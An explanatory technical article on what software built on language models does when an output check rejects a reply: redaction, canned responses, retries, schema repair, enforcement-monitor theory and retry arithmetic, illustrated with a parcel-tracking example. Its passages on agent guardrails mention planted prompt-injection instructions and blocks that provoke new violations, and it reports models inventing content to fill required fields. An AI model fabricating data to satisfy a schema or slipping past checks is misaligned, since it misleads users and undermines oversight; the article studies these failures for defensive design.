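# What to Do When a Language Model's Output Fails a Check: Redaction, Canned Responses and Retries

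## What a system can do when a model's output fails a check

Software built on a language model often runs an output check, a program or a second model that accepts or rejects each output before anything else uses it. Developers also call these checks validators or output guardrails. Some check form, such as whether a piece of data has the fields that the next program expects. Others look for insults, dangerous instructions or personal data. A rejection means only that the output should not go out unchanged. The user is still waiting for an answer, so the designer has to decide beforehand what the user will get.

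### One reply on its way to a customer

Suppose a customer tells an online shop's customer-service assistant that her parcel is late and asks where it is. The shop's program combines her message with its own instructions and her order record into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model's output has two fields: a status for the shop's records and a reply for the customer. The status field reads "in transit", and the reply field reads "Your parcel is with our driver Daniel, on 555 0142, and should reach you by six."

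The system then runs two checks on the output. One compares it with a schema, a formal description of the fields, types and limits that a structured output must satisfy. The shop's schema allows four status values, including "in transit", and the output passes. The other check searches for personal data, finds the driver's number and rejects the output. The fallback path is everything the system does between that rejection and the text appearing on the customer's screen.

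The shop has several options. It can delete the driver's number and release the rest of the reply (redaction). It can send the same prompt again (a redraw), add a line about what was wrong (a retry with feedback), or add firmer instructions about staff details (a stricter prompt). These last three need a retry limit, or the loop might never end. The shop can also replace the reply with a canned response, which is fixed text written in advance, such as "Please call our service line". It can pass the request to a different model, usually a less capable one (model fallback), or to a member of staff. It can also log the failure and send the customer the driver's number anyway. If the schema check had failed instead, say because the model wrote "on its way" for "in transit", a few lines of ordinary code could have corrected the field.

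### What two products offer

Guardrails AI, a software library for output checks, has seven ready-made actions for output that fails a check. Guardrails AI's *OnFail Actions* illustrates each one with the reply "damn you!", which a check for toxic language has rejected. *Reask* sends the model a new request that includes the error message, and a parameter sets the maximum number of retries. *Fix* returns a corrected value supplied by the check, here "you!". *Filter* drops the field that failed and *refrain* withholds the whole output; because this reply is a single value, both leave nothing. *Noop* (for "no operation") returns the reply unchanged and records the failure. *Exception* raises an error in the calling program. *Fix then reask* applies the fix, runs the check again, and asks the model for a new reply only if the fixed text also fails.

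Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, a checking service from Amazon's cloud division AWS, can respond in three ways, according to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. *Block* replaces the content with a preset message, *mask* replaces personal details with tags such as {NAME} or {EMAIL}, and *detect* leaves the content unchanged and reports the finding in a machine-readable trace.

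Sorted by what happens to the text, the ten options fall into six groups.

| Group | What comes out | Guardrails AI | Bedrock Guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | The same output, corrected by code | fix; the first step of fix then reask | – |
| Retry | A new output from the model | reask; the second step of fix then reask | – |
| Redact | The output without the offending part | filter; fix, where the fix is a deletion | mask |
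| Replace | Fixed text, or nothing | refrain | block |
| Pass on | Whatever other code, another model or a person produces | exception | – |
| Log only | The output, unchanged | noop | detect |

The product's own label for an action does not always show which group the action belongs to. Turning "damn you!" into "you!" is called a fix, but the code deletes a word and leaves a poor reply. Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation* describes another such fix, which removes every sentence that the check estimates to be a fabrication.

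An exception leaves the failure for the developer's own code to handle. Depending on which check failed, that code can retry, replace the output or call another model. Guardrails AI recommends exceptions over reasks and fixes once an application becomes complicated. Log-only settings are useful for testing, and AWS suggests running a new policy in detect mode first to see what it would have blocked. Leaving them on after testing is dangerous, because they don't block outputs that fail.

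Working systems use these actions in sequence. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes guardrails for agents, which are models that act through software tools. Before each tool call runs, the guardrail passes it, blocks it or returns corrective feedback such as "Missing required parameter user_id". The agent revises its plan and tries again, up to a configurable limit. Once it reaches the limit, the guardrail blocks the call permanently and alerts a person, who receives the whole history.

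### Soundness and transparency

Computer security had a theory of such mechanisms long before anyone applied them to language models. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) analysed monitors that watch a program one step at a time and terminate it when the next step would break a policy. His first example is a rule against sending messages after the program has read a file. Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that a program breaks at a definite moment and cannot mend afterwards. A ban on phone numbers in replies is a safety property. A monitor of this kind cannot enforce a rule that every customer eventually gets an answer, because the answer could still come later in any unfinished conversation. Schneider also gives a commercial example, in which a monitor can restrict what a seller does after a customer has paid but cannot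 guarantee that the seller delivers.

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003; journal version 2005) sets two requirements for any enforcement mechanism. Soundness means that everything an outsider can observe obeys the policy, so the shop must not send a reply that contains a private number. Transparency means that behaviour which already obeys the policy keeps its meaning, so a harmless reply must arrive as the model wrote it.

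Soundness and transparency are each trivial to achieve alone. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a mechanism that need not be transparent could enforce any policy by emitting the same fixed output whatever the program does. A shop that answered every customer with "Please call our service line" would be sound in this way. A check that accepts everything, on the other hand, is transparent.

The same paper describes four kinds of monitor as automata, abstract machines that read a program's actions in sequence and change state as they go:

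- A truncation automaton lets actions through until a forbidden one comes, then halts the program. This is Schneider's monitor. In the shop, the reply would break off after "our driver Daniel, on".
- A suppression automaton can also drop single actions and let the program continue. If a program attempts a login without authentication, for instance, the automaton swallows it and waits for a proper one. Redaction by deletion works like this.
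- An insertion automaton can add actions but cannot drop any. The paper's example is a San Francisco cable car: when a passenger boards without having shown a ticket, the automaton inserts the showing of a ticket, which does no harm if the passenger shows it again later. Code that appends a missing closing bracket to a piece of data does something similar.
- An edit automaton can drop and insert. Masking a name with a tag takes both powers, and so do most repairs by code. A canned response is the extreme case, in which the automaton suppresses the whole reply and inserts fixed text.

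Edit automata can enforce any property that a program can test on a finished sequence, because they can hold back actions until the sequence so far is valid. They lose this advantage if they must release each valid action before reading the next. In that case, for a program that can produce any sequence, all four kinds of automata can enforce exactly the safety properties.

Chat assistants face much the same condition when they stream a reply, showing it piece by piece as the model writes. Guardrails AI lists only noop and exception as compatible with streaming, which makes sense because nobody can edit text the customer has already read. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) applies the classical theory to streaming with a guardrail that acts on each piece of text before its release.

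Replacement can satisfy both requirements when the system has an independent source for the right answer. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) considers a model that reports, in words, the verified result of a separate solver program. An enforcer computes the conclusion from the solver's result and overwrites the model's stated conclusion with it. This corrects a false report and leaves the conclusion of a faithful one unchanged. The shop could treat its status field this way because its database holds the true status, but it has no such source for the wording of the reply.

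### Why a retry does not fit the theory

In all four machines, the monitor edits the sequence of actions the program gives it. A retry instead discards the output and has the program produce another, and nobody knows in advance what the new output will contain.

Schneider considered something close to this, in which the monitor notifies the program of a violation and lets it substitute another step instead of terminating it. He concluded that allowing notification alongside termination would not change the set of enforceable policies. That result concerns what a monitor can guarantee, but designers mostly retry because the second output is often better. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) uses as its running example a study in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, planned how to rearrange toy blocks. Its first plans were valid for 40 of 100 problems.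 After an exact checking program reported the errors in the rejected plans and GPT-4 revised them, 88 of 100 were valid.

Later theory came closer to modelling retries. *A Theory of Runtime Enforcement, with Results* (Ligatti and Reddy, 2010) models monitors that also transform the results a program gets back from its actions, which earlier models could not represent. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) deals directly with guardrails on agents, but its version of the classical theorem excludes retries by definition. For cases where a block changes what the agent proposes next, it uses a different model, a controlled process in which each guardrail decision affects the following step.

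No measurement of unblocked outputs can show how a system will behave after a block. Two systems could behave identically when nothing is blocked, and their checks could have identical error rates, yet after a block one might stop safely while the other proposes a new violation.

Ray also found the effect in practice. He ran an agent on the same 389 tasks with and without a guardrail. An attacker had planted instructions in material that the agent read. In 34 cases the attack succeeded only without the guardrail, and in 5 only with it. The guardrail helped a good deal overall, but its blocks also caused violations in some runs. A team that plans to retry therefore has to test the check and the retry together.

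### Misses and false alarms

Output checks for language models sometimes accept bad outputs and sometimes reject good ones, whereas the classical theory assumes the monitor can recognize violations. The counts in this table come from the same blocks study, which also had GPT-4 judge 100 plans in place of the exact checking program.

| | Check accepts | Check rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Good output | Correct release: 54 | False alarm: 1 |
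| Bad output | Miss: 38 | Correct rejection: 7 |

The miss rate is the share of bad outputs that the check accepts, here 38 of 45, or 84 per cent. The false-alarm rate is the share of good outputs that it rejects, here 1 of 55, or about 2 per cent. Before the check, 45 per cent of the plans were bad, and among the 92 it accepted, 41 per cent were bad. GPT-4 is an old model, and these rates are no guide to those of current models. But the same arithmetic applies to any check, and a low false-alarm rate is of little use if the check rarely rejects anything.

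*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that, for a model that can produce any text, a check free of both errors exists if and only if some algorithm can decide whether a text breaks the policy. Such an algorithm exists for a list of banned phrasings, but not for some policies about meaning, such as one that forbids all false statements of arithmetic and no true ones. The proof gives no minimum for the average error and does not rule out an exact check on outputs of limited length, so it is little help in estimating how often the shop's own check will be wrong, which the shop has to measure.

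When a check still makes errors, reducing the number of bad outputs it misses usually means blocking more good ones. Ray tuned judge models on 97 ordinary instructions and 35 malicious ones to keep the share of malicious instructions they missed under a chosen limit. With the limit at 10 per cent, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1 per cent of the malicious instructions and wrongly blocked 78 per cent of the ordinary ones. At 5 per cent, the tuning procedure set all 23 judges to block everything, largely because half of 35 examples is too few to certify that limit for any judge, however accurate. With more examples, the judges would probably block fewer ordinary instructions, but still some.

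Every miss breaks soundness, and so does silent pass-through, in which a system releases output that failed a check or was never checked, without any sign of this. Silent pass-through often happens when a check crashes and the system fails open, meaning it releases the output anyway. A system that fails closed withholds the output instead. Output that never reached the check isn't counted in the check's error rates, so those rates can be excellent even when the system is releasing unchecked output.

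A check is no longer transparent to the customer when a false alarm deprives her of a good answer. How much she loses depends on the fallback. A retry may give her an equivalent reply a few seconds later, while a canned response leaves her without an answer.

However, the formal requirement covers only output that was already valid. The reply with Daniel's number was invalid, so the shop could replace all of it with "Please call our service line" and still count as both sound and transparent. Deleting only the number would have been just as sound, and the customer would still have learned that her parcel was coming by six.

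## Identifying what failed and repairing it without the model

A few lines of code can change "on its way" to "in transit", but they can't fix a refusal or an output that stopped mid-sentence. The fallback path therefore has to start by identifying the type of failure. Some of the evidence is in the other fields of the API response, the data in which the vendor's server returns the model's text.

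### Six kinds of failure

Programs usually ask for structured output in JSON, a text format that stores named fields and their values inside brackets. A parser turns the text into data, and a validator then checks the data against the schema. The API response also includes a code for why the model stopped writing. One possible reason is that it reached the token limit, the largest number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the request allows. The codes in this table come from two developer guides, Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* and OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*.

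| Failure | How it shows | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Text that does not parse | The parser reports invalid JSON, and the stop code is normal | Repair by code, then a second validation |
| Valid JSON that breaks the schema | The validator names the field and the broken rule | Repair by code if only one correction is possible, otherwise a retry with feedback |
| Output that ends at the token limit | Stop code "max_tokens" (Anthropic); "length", or the status "incomplete" (OpenAI) | A retry with a higher limit or a smaller task |
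| A refusal in place of data | Stop code "refusal" (Anthropic); text in a separate refusal field (OpenAI); sometimes only a parse error | Another model, a canned response or a changed request |
| Policy violation | A rejection in the check's own log, often of well-formed output; "content_filter" if the vendor's filter stopped the model (OpenAI) | Redaction, a stricter prompt or a canned response |
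| Error in the check itself | A crash or timeout, with no verdict on the output | Another run of the check, then failing open or closed |

A truncated object and a refusal in prose can both produce the parser message "invalid JSON", so the program should read the stop code first. The HTTP status is not enough to identify a refusal, because Anthropic sends refusals with status 200, the code for a successful request. The stop code is not always enough either. In a sample response from August 2024 in OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, a refusal has the same stop code as a finished answer, "stop", and only the refusal field distinguishes the two.

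If the log omits the stop code, nobody can reliably classify the failure afterwards. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, found one empty output that had used exactly 4,096 tokens, the limit for that request. The model had probably run out of tokens before it wrote any text, but without the stop code the failure was recorded as a parse error. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), a study of how models play against opponents, also lacks the stop code in some of its records, so an incomplete string there may or may not mean truncation. Together AI's *Troubleshooting structured output generation* lists "unterminated string" errors and repeated newlines as common symptoms of truncated output, but these are clues rather than proof.

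Some refusals carry no flag. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, gave models a social-media post that showed the number of replies but not their text, along with a schema that required a summary of the replies. In all 40 trials, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 explained in prose why it could not fill in the fields, which a parser reports as broken JSON. On a similar task about support tickets, the larger Claude Opus 4.8 returned valid JSON in its own format, with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason. A program can recognize that response if the developer wrote a check for it. Neither refusal needs a format repair, because the input lacked the facts the schema required.

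The check can also fail to reach a verdict, especially if it is itself a language model. In *Hybrid AI Patterns*, Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026) require systems that combine models with logical rules to record separately whether a call failed, a reply was malformed, a judge could not decide or the rules left the question open. In their software, a failed call leaves an error with its reason and adds no data. An output check needs to make the same distinctions. A timeout recorded as a rejection looks like the model's error even though nothing judged the output, and one recorded as a pass lets the output through unchecked.

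### What went wrong in 3,997 attempts

Verma's October 2026 study covers the first two rows of the table in detail. Nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered questions from two public sets in three steps: listing the entities in the question, gathering facts about them, and writing an answer. The prompt for each step contained a schema and an instruction to return only JSON. Pydantic, a Python validation library, checked every output. When an output failed, the program sent the error message back to the model and requested a new output, up to three times.

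Of the 3,997 attempts, 1,126 failed, or 28.2 per cent. A classifier gave each failure one main category.

| What was wrong | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| JSON inside a markdown fence | 681 | 60.5% |
| Length limit broken | 263 | 23.4% |
| Identifier in the wrong pattern | 126 | 11.2% |
| The schema itself in place of data | 38 | 3.4% |
| Prose before the JSON | 9 | 0.8% |
| Value outside the allowed list | 8 | 0.7% |
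| Other text that does not parse | 1 | 0.1% |

A markdown fence is a pair of lines with three backticks each, above and below a block of code. Chat programs use it to display the code neatly. The prompt told the models to leave fences out, and a strict parser stops at the first backtick.

These shares mostly reflect one model, Haiku 4.5, which produced 878 of the 1,126 failures. Without it, the failure rate drops to 9.3 per cent. Only Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 wrote fences. Three other models failed at similar rates, between 13 and 16 per cent, but for different reasons. GPT-4o mini mostly broke the identifier pattern, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly wrote too much, and GPT-4o mostly returned the schema. A team therefore can't choose the right repair from someone else's totals, or even from its own overall failure rate.

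Verma then removed the fences from the 681 stored outputs and validated the contents, and only 327 (48.0 per cent) passed. The other 354 had a further fault that did not appear in the original parse error: 327 broke a length limit (the same number by coincidence), 26 broke the identifier pattern and one lacked a required field. Removing the fence repaired 37 of Sonnet 5's 41 wrapped outputs but only 290 of Haiku 4.5's 640.

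The hidden faults also affected the retries. None of Haiku 4.5's 475 first attempts validated, because every one had a fence. By Verma's counts for the three steps, 261 of them would have passed if the program had removed the fence. Instead, the program sent the parse error back to the model. Of the 475 second attempts, 240 passed and 165 still had a fence. From the third attempt on, no output had a fence, and every failure was a length violation. The retries repaired 451 of the 475 outputs.

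The other 24 used up all their attempts, and the final error in each was a field over its length limit. The same field had been too long in every attempt, but the program reported only the parse failure as long as the fence was there. It sent the length error only once before the attempts ran out in 23 of the 24 cases, and twice in the other. Across all nine models, 354 of the 1,101 retry messages (32.2 per cent) gave only the parse error although the output inside the fence also broke the schema.

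It seems sensible to name the hidden fault in the first retry message, but Verma did not test whether this would help. Every retry in the study included an error message, so the results cannot separate the effect of the message from that of trying again. Verma alone wrote the schemas and the classifier and labeled failures by hand. In a blind check, those labels matched the classifier on 69 of 100 failures, though the stored records contained no case where the classifier had broken its own rules. The schemas were only in the prompt, with no vendor mode to enforce them, and nobody checked whether the valid answers were true.

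Sometimes the schema itself needs repair. Eight of Sonnet 4.6's failures were notes of 251 to 315 characters in a field limited to 250. When Verma validated the same stored outputs against higher limits, all 18 of that model's length failures passed. But a limit may be a real requirement, for example because a database column has a fixed width. The way a schema expresses a limit can also obscure the cause of a failure. Verma's identifier pattern set both the allowed characters and a maximum of 31 characters, so the validator reported an overlong identifier as a pattern violation. Allowing more kinds of characters in response to that error would not have fixed it.

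### Removing a fence, step by step

Suppose the shop has begun to send replies as phone notifications, and its schema now limits the reply field to 60 characters. Inside a markdown fence, the model returns:

```
{"status": "in transit",
 "reply": "Your parcel has left our depot and will arrive by six today unless the road closure continues."}
```

1. The parser finds a backtick where a bracket should be and reports invalid JSON at the first character.
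2. The repair code removes the opening fence, any language label attached to it, and the closing fence. It leaves everything in between as it was.
3. The validator checks the remaining text. The status passes. The reply has 94 characters and fails.
4. The program logs both findings, "fence removed" and "reply: 94 characters, limit 60", and keeps the original output.

If the reply had been short enough, the shop could have passed the output to its other checks without a second request. Because it was too long, the shop can put the length limit in the retry message. If the shop logged only "fence removed", it would count this output as repaired even though it was still too long.

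Code could also make the output valid by cutting the reply after 60 characters. The customer would read "Your parcel has left our depot and will arrive by six today", a promise that was not in the full reply.

### How a repair can change the content

Removing a code fence is safe because it contains no information about the parcel. Renaming a field is nearly as safe when the intended name is obvious. *Less Is More* (2026) describes a small model in a mobile app that translated the field name "hints" into Portuguese along with the text, and a fixed list of names can reverse that. Other common repairs require guessing what the model meant, and validation can't distinguish a wrong guess from a right one.

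Type conversion is often on by default. In the default mode that Verma used, Pydantic converts values to the required type where it can and ignores fields that the schema does not list. If the schema requires a number, the order number "00417" becomes 417 and no longer matches the shop's records. If the model adds a field called "warning", Pydantic drops it without raising an error.

Missing brackets are riskier, because brackets show which items belong together. In *Right Values, Wrong Places*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to arrange 48 records in a nested structure, such as students within classes within schools. In one test Gemma 4 12B, an open-weight model from Google, kept 97.2 per cent of the values but put only 53.4 per cent in the right place. It often closed a bracket too early, which put later groups at the wrong level. These were the model's own errors, but a repair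 program that puts a bracket in the wrong position creates the same kind of fault, and a loose schema will accept it.

Repair libraries insert missing brackets. *GutenOCR* (2026), a project on reading text from page images, used one called json_repair, which tries to recover data despite unbalanced brackets, missing commas and extra text. The project's own code then moved any coordinates outside the image to its edge. This makes scoring easier, but it replaces an impossible position with a possible one.

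If the output stopped at the token limit, closing its brackets can make a partial list look complete. *LLM-as-RNN* (2026), which has models keep running notes on a sequence of cases, reports that truncation sometimes removed whole fields, including the one for missed diagnoses. *templar* (2026), a system that builds templates for radiology reports, repairs truncated output more cautiously, keeping only the structures that the model completed and adding no content. If nothing usable remains, the output still counts as a failure. This avoids invented data, but the result may lack items, so the program should mark it as partial. It may also contain repetitions, because some models repeated the same components until they reached the limit.

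*Beyond Successful Play* uses a narrow repair. When one model's JSON was malformed, the program recovered the chosen move only if the text contained exactly one complete field for it. The program counted 24 such repairs in 5,000 decisions, which lets readers judge how much the repairs could have affected the results. If a program repaired every malformed answer and kept no count, readers couldn't tell how often the model failed.

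Default values do the most direct harm. If the status field is missing, code can fill it with the first allowed value, and if that value is "delivered", a parcel still in transit is recorded as delivered. *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for extracting data from images, similarly prompted models to fill a missing required field with the schema's default or, if there was none, the first allowed value. For free text, its usual placeholder was a row of hash signs, which is clearly not real data.

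*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three states when scoring extracted data: a value, an explicit null (the JSON word for "no value") and an absent field. Repair code should preserve this distinction. Otherwise, Opus 4.8's refusal could turn into data. A validator that ignores unlisted fields and has a default for every listed one will accept {"status": "insufficient_data"} as a support ticket from, say, a customer with a neutral mood and no complaints.

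### What structured-output modes guarantee

Vendors can prevent many format failures while the model is writing. Constrained decoding turns the schema into a grammar and, before the model chooses each token, rules out those the grammar does not allow at that point. In the shop's status field, the model could then write only one of the four permitted values. OpenAI introduced such a mode in August 2024. Anthropic opened a public test in November 2025 and made the feature generally available in February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025).

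In late 2026, both vendors promise that their full modes return JSON that parses, with the right types and all required fields, so Markdown fences and prose before the JSON should disappear. For its older JSON mode, OpenAI promises only that the output will parse.

Anthropic's *Structured outputs* and OpenAI's guide both state that output may still not match the schema if the model refuses or the response is truncated. Anthropic adds a smaller exception, which is that a value from a fixed list may come back with different capitalization, such as "in Transit", with no error and a normal stop code. Grammars can also contribute to truncation. *TruncProof* (2026) found that models constrained by a grammar still reached the token limit, mainly because they filled their JSON with unnecessary spaces. In 2024 OpenAI's Ted Sanders, quoted in Willison's *OpenAI structured outputs*, called failures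 in grammar-constrained modes rarer "but more catastrophic", since a confused model can go on producing valid text until it reaches the limit.

The modes also enforce only part of what a schema can express. Anthropic does not enforce text lengths or numerical ranges during decoding. Its software development kit moves those rules into the field descriptions for the model to read, and some of the kit's functions check them after the output arrives. So Anthropic's mode would have removed Haiku 4.5's fences but not guaranteed that the text inside them met the length limits. OpenAI enforces numerical ranges, patterns and list sizes, but its list of supported rules for text does not include length.

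A grammar cannot make the content true, and a strict schema can make it less accurate. When Usman let GPT-5.5 answer in prose, it made up an account of the unseen replies in 2 per cent of trials. With required fields in the prompt, it did so in all 40 trials. An extra value meaning "insufficient evidence" reduced GPT-5.5's rate to zero, so it is worth adding, but it did not fix the problem in smaller models. Under constrained decoding, five open-weight models invented the replies in every trial even though the grammar allowed them to decline. Minimum list sizes cause a similar problem. *Padding to k* (2026) looked at documents from which a model had extracted exactly the right items when the schema set no minimum. When the prompt set a minimum above the true number, about a third of the model's lists contained false entries.

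Zhang and colleagues imposed a grammar that specified how the brackets nested. This stopped Gemma from closing them too early, but most of the outputs that would have had this error instead lacked an entire top-level group of records. Every output was correct only when the grammar also specified the number of groups. That worked because the researchers knew the number in advance, but it is usually unknown when a program extracts data from a new document.

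Neither vendor's mode checks that fields agree with each other. Verma's schemas had four such rules, which Pydantic checked after the output arrived. One required the stated number of facts to equal the number listed, and another required a confidence above 0.8 to be labeled "high". None of the 2,875 outputs that reached these checks broke them, but another 1,122 had already failed on something else and were never tested against them. A grammar would accept the status "delivered" beside a reply that promises the parcel by six, since each field is valid on its own, so the shop has to write its own check that the two agree.

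## Retrying after a format or schema failure

Code can't shorten the shop's 94-character reply to 60 characters without risking a change in meaning, so the shop has to prompt the model again. Retrying suits format and schema failures better than most other failures, because the validator can report exactly which rule the output broke and can test a new output in a fraction of a second. The designer still has to decide what to put in the second prompt, how many attempts to allow, and what to send the customer if they all fail.

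### Writing the retry prompt

A retry with feedback for the overlong reply might look like this:

```
Write a phone notification that answers the customer's message,
using the order record. [message and record as before]

Your previous output:
{"status": "in transit",
 "reply": "Your parcel has left our depot and will arrive by six today unless the road closure continues."}

Problem: "reply" has 94 characters. The limit is 60.

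Return the complete JSON object with both fields. "status" must be
one of the four allowed values. "reply" must have at most 60
characters and must keep any condition on the delivery time.
```

The retry prompt repeats the original task, shows the rejected output, names the violation and states the required form. It repeats the task because a new request carries nothing over from the old one. It includes the rejected output so that the model can keep the correct fields and change only the faulty one. It specifies that the model must return the complete object, because a model told about one faulty field may return only that field.

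The wording of the error message can matter a good deal. Handschuh and colleagues had a model turn policy sentences, such as one requiring a receipt for claims above 500 francs, into rules in a formal language called FrameX. Some drafts had a comma where the language requires a semicolon. The model repaired these drafts at the first request in 5 of 10 runs when the message was "expected ';'", and in 10 of 10 when it was an instruction to use semicolons instead of commas. Across 36 drafts for 12 policies, messages that stated the fix raised repairs within two attempts from 8 of 15 to 14 of 15. The samples are small and FrameX is obscure, so wording may matter less for JSON, which models are well trained on. But JSON parsers also produce unhelpful messages. For example, Python's standard parser reports a markdown fence only as "Expecting value: line 1 column 1 (char 0)".

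The description of the violation in a retry prompt should come from the check, not from the model. Handschuh and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models became less accurate when they tried to correct themselves without any outside signal.

A redraw needs no error message, but it must be able to produce a different output. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, and at zero the same prompt gives nearly the same output every time. A cache causes the same problem. FrameX stores every model answer and returns the stored one for an identical request until someone asks for a fresh answer, so a redraw would get the rejected output back.

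### When to stop

Handschuh and colleagues call this procedure Critique and Repair. With a limit of three attempts, as in their sample program, it works like this:

1. The program classifies the failure. A reply in the wrong format qualifies for another attempt. A model call that failed ends the procedure, and the program records the reason.
2. The program stores the check's message with the number of the attempt.
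3. It compares the message with the one from the previous attempt. If the two are the same, it records that the repair has stalled and stops.
4. If the message is new and attempts remain, it sends the task, the rejected draft and the message as a new request.
5. After the third failure it records that it gave up, along with the last message.

In five live runs, three drafts passed without repair and two passed after one repair. The pattern also rules out some repairs that other systems would make in code. If a model answers "ja" where the schema requires "yes", the program is not allowed to translate the word, because Handschuh and colleagues count that as a guess.

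Stopping when a failure repeats saves calls if the model is stuck, but it can end the retries too early. In Verma's retry loop, Haiku 4.5 often repeated its markdown fence on the second attempt, yet most of those cases passed on a later attempt. A designer could allow one repetition, or reword the message after the first one.

Once the attempts run out, the system needs a result that does not depend on the model producing valid output. *Grounded Optimization* (Indukuri and Agrawal, 2026) describes a program that rewrites résumés and checks that each rewrite keeps every job and loses at most one bullet point per job. If a rewrite fails, the next prompt states the required counts. After three failed retries, ordinary code merges the best rewrite with the original text so that nothing the candidate wrote is lost. This works because the original résumé is already an acceptable answer. The shop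 has no original reply to fall back on, but it could send a short fixed notice built from the status in its database.

### How many attempts to allow

Suppose each attempt passes the check with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the system makes at most *k* attempts, counting the first. A retry limit of 2 therefore means *k* = 3. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of success is

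1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

The system makes a second call only if the first fails, and a third only if the first two fail. The expected number of calls is therefore 1 + (1 − *p*) + … + (1 − *p*)^(*k* − 1), which equals

(1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*) / *p*.

If each call independently has a 70 per cent chance of passing the check (*p* = 0.7) and the system allows up to three calls (*k* = 3), the chance of success is 1 − 0.027, or 97.3 per cent. The expected number of calls is 1 + 0.3 + 0.09 = 1.39, so allowing two retries looks worthwhile.

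Now suppose that 5 per cent of inputs can never succeed, perhaps because the order record lacks a fact that the schema requires. The other 95 per cent behave as before. Success within three attempts falls to 0.95 × 97.3 = 92.4 per cent. The average number of calls rises to 0.95 × 1.39 + 0.05 × 3 = 1.47, because every input that can't succeed uses all three attempts.

| Attempts allowed | Success, all inputs alike | Calls | Success, 5% hopeless | Calls |
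|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 1.00 | 66.5% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 97.3% | 1.39 | 92.4% | 1.47 |
| 5 | 99.8% | 1.43 | 94.8% | 1.60 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 1.43 | 95.0% | 1.86 |

No retry limit can lift success above 95 per cent in the second case. Each retry is also less likely to succeed than the last, because hopeless inputs make up a growing share of those that remain. After three failures, about two thirds of the remaining inputs are hopeless, so a fourth attempt succeeds 24 per cent of the time instead of 70. After five failures the figure is 3 per cent. Some customers also wait longer than the average. If a call takes four seconds, a customer with a hopeless input waits twelve seconds for three failed calls before the fallback starts.

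The formula can greatly overestimate the pass rate after retries because real inputs vary in difficulty. In *Prompt2Craft* (Isume, Kiyokawa and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's o4-mini designed objects such as chairs and trucks from a photograph and a list of available blocks. Code checked each design's format, looked for colliding parts and tested the object in a physics simulator. Of 800 first designs, 63.4 per cent passed. If every photograph had been equally hard, up to two redraws would have raised this to 95.1 per cent, but the actual figure was 85.0.

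The gap is wider in program repair. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini make six first attempts at each of 75 real bugs from Python projects. About 60 per cent of the attempts passed the tests for the bug. After a failed attempt, only 29.8 per cent of redraws passed, because the failures were concentrated among the harder bugs. They retried each of the 181 failures in five ways. All five retries failed in 63 cases and all five passed in 17. If every failure had been equally easy to recover from, the same success rates would have produced about 19 cases where all five failed and 1 where all five passed.

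Sometimes the formula does fit. Aphale and Singh (2026) had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, write programs that made a simulated robot arm lift or stack cubes (*Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*). On 700 scenes, 19.3 per cent of first programs worked, and redraws raised the total to 73.1 per cent within six attempts. The formula gives 72.4 per cent. The scenes were probably similar enough in difficulty for one average success rate to describe them.

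A team should therefore log how often the second, third and fourth attempts succeed, because the first-attempt success rate alone isn't enough to set a retry limit. It should stop retrying at the point where another call is no longer worth its cost.

### Feedback or a redraw

To find out whether feedback helps, a study has to compare it with a redraw.

*Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (Rykhtik, 2026) made this comparison on 72 Python, SQL and shell tasks with two small models, Ornith 1.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B. A check ran each program on public examples where it could, and hidden tests later graded the final answers. If the check rejected the first program, the model got one more attempt. For the retry with feedback, the prompt also included the rejected program, the check's diagnostic and the words "Correct the solution. Return only one code block."

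One redraw raised the share of correct answers from 51.4 to 59.7 per cent for Ornith and from 55.6 to 62.5 per cent for Gemma. One retry with feedback raised it to 52.8 per cent for Ornith and 63.9 per cent for Gemma. None of the four planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, so the study does not show that either method is better or that the two are equally good.

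The table converts the results of all four studies to one scale, the share of failed first attempts that a later attempt recovered.

| Study and model | Failed first attempts | Further attempts | Redraw | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rykhtik, Ornith | 18 | 1 | 33% | 6% |
| Rykhtik, Gemma | 23 | 1 | 22% | 26% |
| Isume and colleagues, o4-mini | 293 | up to 2 | 59% | 38% |
| Ye and colleagues, gpt-5.4-mini | 181 | 1 | 30% | 35–40% |
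| Aphale and Singh, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 252 | up to 5 | 68% | 85% |

Isume and colleagues allowed many designs two redraws but only one retry with feedback. A redraw could follow any failure, but a second retry with feedback could follow only a failure in the simulator, and most failures happened earlier, when parts collided. Among the studies that gave both methods the same number of attempts, only Aphale and Singh's shows a clear difference. Feedback recovered 85.3 per cent of their failures and redraws recovered 68.3 per cent, and the advantage held when both methods were limited to the same number of tokens.

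To generate feedback, a program assigned each failure one of 14 labels and looked up a short text for that label, such as an instruction to call the lift function after grasping the object. The model then wrote a new program without seeing its previous one.

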